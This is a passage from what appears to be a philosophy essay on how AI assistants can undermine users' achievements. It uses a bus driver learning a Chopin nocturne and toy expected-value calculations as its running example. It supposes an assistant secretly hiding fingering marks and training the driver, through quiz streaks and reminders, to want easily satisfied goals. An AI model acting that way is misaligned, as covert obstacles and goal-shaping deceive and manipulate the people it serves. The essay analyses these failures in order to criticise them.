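When *A* is small or missing from the objective, the system will do whatever it can do better than the person. Each decision may look sensible by itself. Suppose *A* is 7, so that the driver's attempt is worth 8.75 and the system's performance is worth 10. If the system considers only tonight's piece, it should play. But suppose learning this piece would raise the driver's chance of success with later ones to 85%. Each later attempt would then be worth 10.45, which is 0.45 more than the system's performance, and three of them would make up the 1.25 lost on the first. A system that took account of the next few pieces would teach him.

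Achievements can also become more valuable when they are rare. A driver who cooks, mends his bicycle and runs a choir may not miss learning one nocturne. But if systems have taken over the cooking and the repairs, and the choir has closed, the piano may be the only difficult thing he still does. A single household can therefore face the same danger as Bostrom's and Danaher's automated worlds. A system that compares itself with the driver one task at a time won't detect this danger.

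It is hard to tell from the evidence whether help makes people less able. Ruan cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which generative AI made customer-support workers more productive and helped the less experienced most. Noy and Zhang found a similar pattern in professional writing in 2023. Beginners may have improved because the systems taught them something, or because the systems supplied what they didn't know. One way to find out would be to take the systems away after a year and compare the workers with others who never had them. Ruan notes that these studies cover limited tasks over fairly short periods, so they can't show whether people lose skills in the long run. In 2026 Ferdman described the loss of human capacities as a structural threat to flourishing, but the productivity figures can't settle whether that is true.

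Losing a skill isn't always bad for someone. The driver may never do long division again and be no worse off. It matters more if he loses a skill he wanted, or one he needs to check the system's work.

### Inventing obstacles

Whether hiding the fingering would raise *A* depends on what makes achievements valuable. On Bradford's theory, the driver's extra effort would count towards the value of his achievement. Hirji would give that effort less credit, because the missing marks get in the way of his playing much as the housework got in the way of Judith's poetry. On Hurka's account, the driver would gain something if he had to work out a complicated fingering, but not if he only had to squint at a blurred page.

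A better theory would therefore help, but the system would still rely on an estimate of *A*. If struggle raised the estimate at all, some obstacles would increase it without benefiting the driver.

Developers might try to prevent this by counting failure as a loss. Suppose each failure subtracts a further *F* from the value of the driver's attempt, because he gave up his evenings for nothing. With *A* at 9, his ordinary attempt beats the recording only if *F* is less than 1, while his attempt with the hidden marks beats it as long as *F* is less than 5. Any penalty large enough to stop the system from hiding the marks would therefore also stop it from letting him try in the ordinary way. The thresholds depend on the numbers chosen, but a penalty for failure always discourages honest attempts too.

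A ban on obstacles would go too far. Piano teachers sometimes make pupils play with one hand or without the pedal, and Suits pointed out that games consist of obstacles the players accept. But the pupil knows what the teacher has done and can refuse, whereas the driver doesn't know that the system hid the marks. If he found out, he would reasonably feel that it had wasted his time, even if he had learned the piece.

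A better rule lets the system make a task harder only if the person has agreed to it. He could ask for a score without fingering, and the total of 12 would then be a reason to give him one. This treats achievement as something he may choose to pursue, without authorising the system to maximise it. But the system could get round the rule by persuading him to want whatever obstacles scored best.

### Instilling goals that are easy to satisfy

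Suppose the system offers the driver a guess-the-composer quiz after his practice. It counts how many days in a row he has taken the quiz and sends him cheerful reminders. After a few months he has stopped practising. Each evening he wants to extend his run of quiz days, and he nearly always does.

A system that added up satisfied preferences could count this as an improvement. If each trivial target adds only 0.5 when met, each attempt subtracts 0.1, and 99% of attempts succeed, then fifty targets have a total expected value of 19.75, almost twice that of the attempt to learn the nocturne. Like Parfit's addict, the driver now has desires that are easy to satisfy, and the quiz has also captured his values, just as the step counter's score captured other people's.

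*Constructive Alignment* argues that an objective of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets them to comply by shaping what they want. Ruan makes a similar point about markets, that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create or intensify. The driver's choices each evening would be real, and his ratings would be sincere.

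If the system learns from his responses, and he responds better to quizzes than to scales, training can move it towards offering quizzes without anyone having planned it.

It is sometimes acceptable for a system to affect what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that people may practise an art form so that they come to appreciate it more. The driver may only half like Chopin now and love him after six months of lessons. That change would resemble Kate's growing attachment to surgery. The quiz and the lessons would both have changed what he wants, and he might be glad of either change.

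### Asking what help someone wants

The system could ask the driver whether he wants to hear the piece or learn it. Suppose it assigns equal probability to *A* being 0 or 12. Without asking, it does best by playing the recording, for a value of 10. If it asks and he doesn't care about learning (*A* = 0), it still plays the recording. If he does care (*A* = 12), it teaches him, which gives a value of 12.5 even if its teaching is no better than learning alone. The average is then 11.25, so asking is worthwhile if the question itself reduces the value by less than 1.25.

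Ellis and colleagues worry that questions interrupt people and become a burden. If a programmer had to say before every line whether she wanted to write it herself, she would soon give up on the assistant. The assistant would do better to ask about whole projects and remember the answers. The driver could say in January that he wants to learn the nocturne, and the system could then offer hints whenever he got stuck.

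Someone learning to play a nocturne might still ask an AI system for a recording when he is tired. The system can play it without doing much harm, because hearing the nocturne doesn't prevent him from learning it. But once a crossword solver sees an answer, she can no longer work it out herself. When a system isn't sure what kind of help someone wants, it should start with help that leaves the achievement possible, such as a hint about how a crossword clue works.

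Asking people what they want works well against unwanted help and secret obstacles. It works less well against goals the system has instilled, because by then the driver will say he wants the quiz.

### Endorsement on reflection

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out how it wants its Claude models to behave, describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the company treats the case differently if the person has said he wants to improve his own abilities. By this standard, the system should teach the bus driver and play for his neighbour.

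In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to consider together what the person wants right now, his deeper goals, his right to make decisions about his own life, and his long-term flourishing. It gives no formula for combining them. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules because rules don't cover every case, and it accepts that this makes the model's behaviour less predictable. It also acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document. The constitution therefore shows what Anthropic is aiming for but doesn't establish how a model will treat the driver in March.

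What the driver would endorse on reflection is a good test for his tired evenings. If he thought about the past month, he would probably say that he wanted to practise more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such informed preferences as only a partial solution. They work when a person learns more about what he already wanted, but they give no clear answer when his values have changed. For example, after a year of quizzes, the driver might reflect carefully and endorse them.

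The system could ask what he would have said before the year began. But as a teenager, Kate might not have endorsed a life of surgery, and this doesn't make her attachment to it a mistake. It seems more useful to ask whether he approves of the way his goal changed. Anthropic suggests a similar test for manipulation, which is whether Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing the influence or would expect the person to be upset to discover it. The hidden fingering marks clearly fail this test. The quiz might pass, because the driver saw every reminder and didn't mind. The test is therefore better at detecting secret obstacles than goals that shift slowly and in plain view.

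### The ideal of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating preferences as the target for AI systems. Someone's preferences can be incomplete, change, and depend on other people, so it is often unclear which ones a system should satisfy. They propose that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their roles. For example, a general-purpose assistant should try to be a good assistant, much as a person hired for the job would.

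A good assistant, in their account, doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't try to optimise his life. It leaves room for his values to grow without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so the driver's assistant shouldn't help him practise with the windows open at midnight.

This ideal handles the three failures better than any of the five objectives alone. A good assistant wouldn't take over a piece someone wanted to learn, hide his fingering marks, or train him to want quizzes. But the ideal does well here partly because we already know how a decent person would behave in those cases. It gives less guidance where good human assistants would disagree, such as on how strongly to remind the driver of his plans in March. It also doesn't give developers a training target as precise as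 a total of 10.25. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers can train systems on people's judgements about good assistance, and that existing methods already do something close to this.

Uncertainty is the most useful part of the ideal for disputes about achievement. Philosophers haven't settled whether *A* is zero for the driver, so a system shouldn't act as though they had. Developers could represent the doubt with probabilities, such as a 40% chance that *A* is zero and a 60% chance that it is 15. The average would then be 9, which is just enough to favour his attempt. But even an unlikely theory can easily sway the average if it gives achievement an enormous value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow for uncertainty that a system can't express as a probability. In that case it seems wiser to keep both the recording and the lesson available than to calculate which is better.

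They think that everyone with a stake in these systems should negotiate the standards. Because that would be slow, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems approximate what the parties would agree on, using fewer resources. *Position* accepts the criticism of preferences but objects that if the parties hold bad values, a fair negotiation may approve them. Suppose that most users and every company agreed that assistants should keep people entertained and never mention abandoned plans. The agreement might be fair, but it would still be bad for the driver.

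The objection supports some minimum protections, such as a right to know when a system has made a task harder. Reasonable people disagree about whether playing Chopin is better than listening to him. The objection doesn't support a fixed answer to that question, which each person can decide for themselves.

### Limiting influence on people's goals

Since no test reliably separates good changes in someone's goals from bad ones, developers could also limit how much a system gains by changing them. A system that earns more when people return every day has an incentive to make them want to return. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published framework for how its models should behave, says that responses should aim to benefit the user, not to increase revenue or time on the site that does the user no good. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to be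 engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it improves their lives and not because they feel compelled.

These statements rule out a bad motive for offering the quiz, but they don't establish whether the driver benefits more from a lesson or a recording, which was the original question. A company could also sincerely believe that its quiz benefits him, and cite his ratings as evidence.

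OpenAI also has ChatGPT remind users to take a break during long sessions. The purpose of a reminder is clear, and the user can ignore it. But the length of a session doesn't reliably show whether someone is pursuing his own goals. The driver might spend three hours having the system correct his left hand, while the quiz that has replaced the piano altogether takes ten minutes a day.

As a more direct check, developers could have the system record the goals the driver stated and show them to him every few months, along with any targets it had suggested since. He could then drop the quiz, go back to the nocturne, or decide that he prefers the quiz. To keep the check unbiased, developers would have to make the system's reward independent of his choice.
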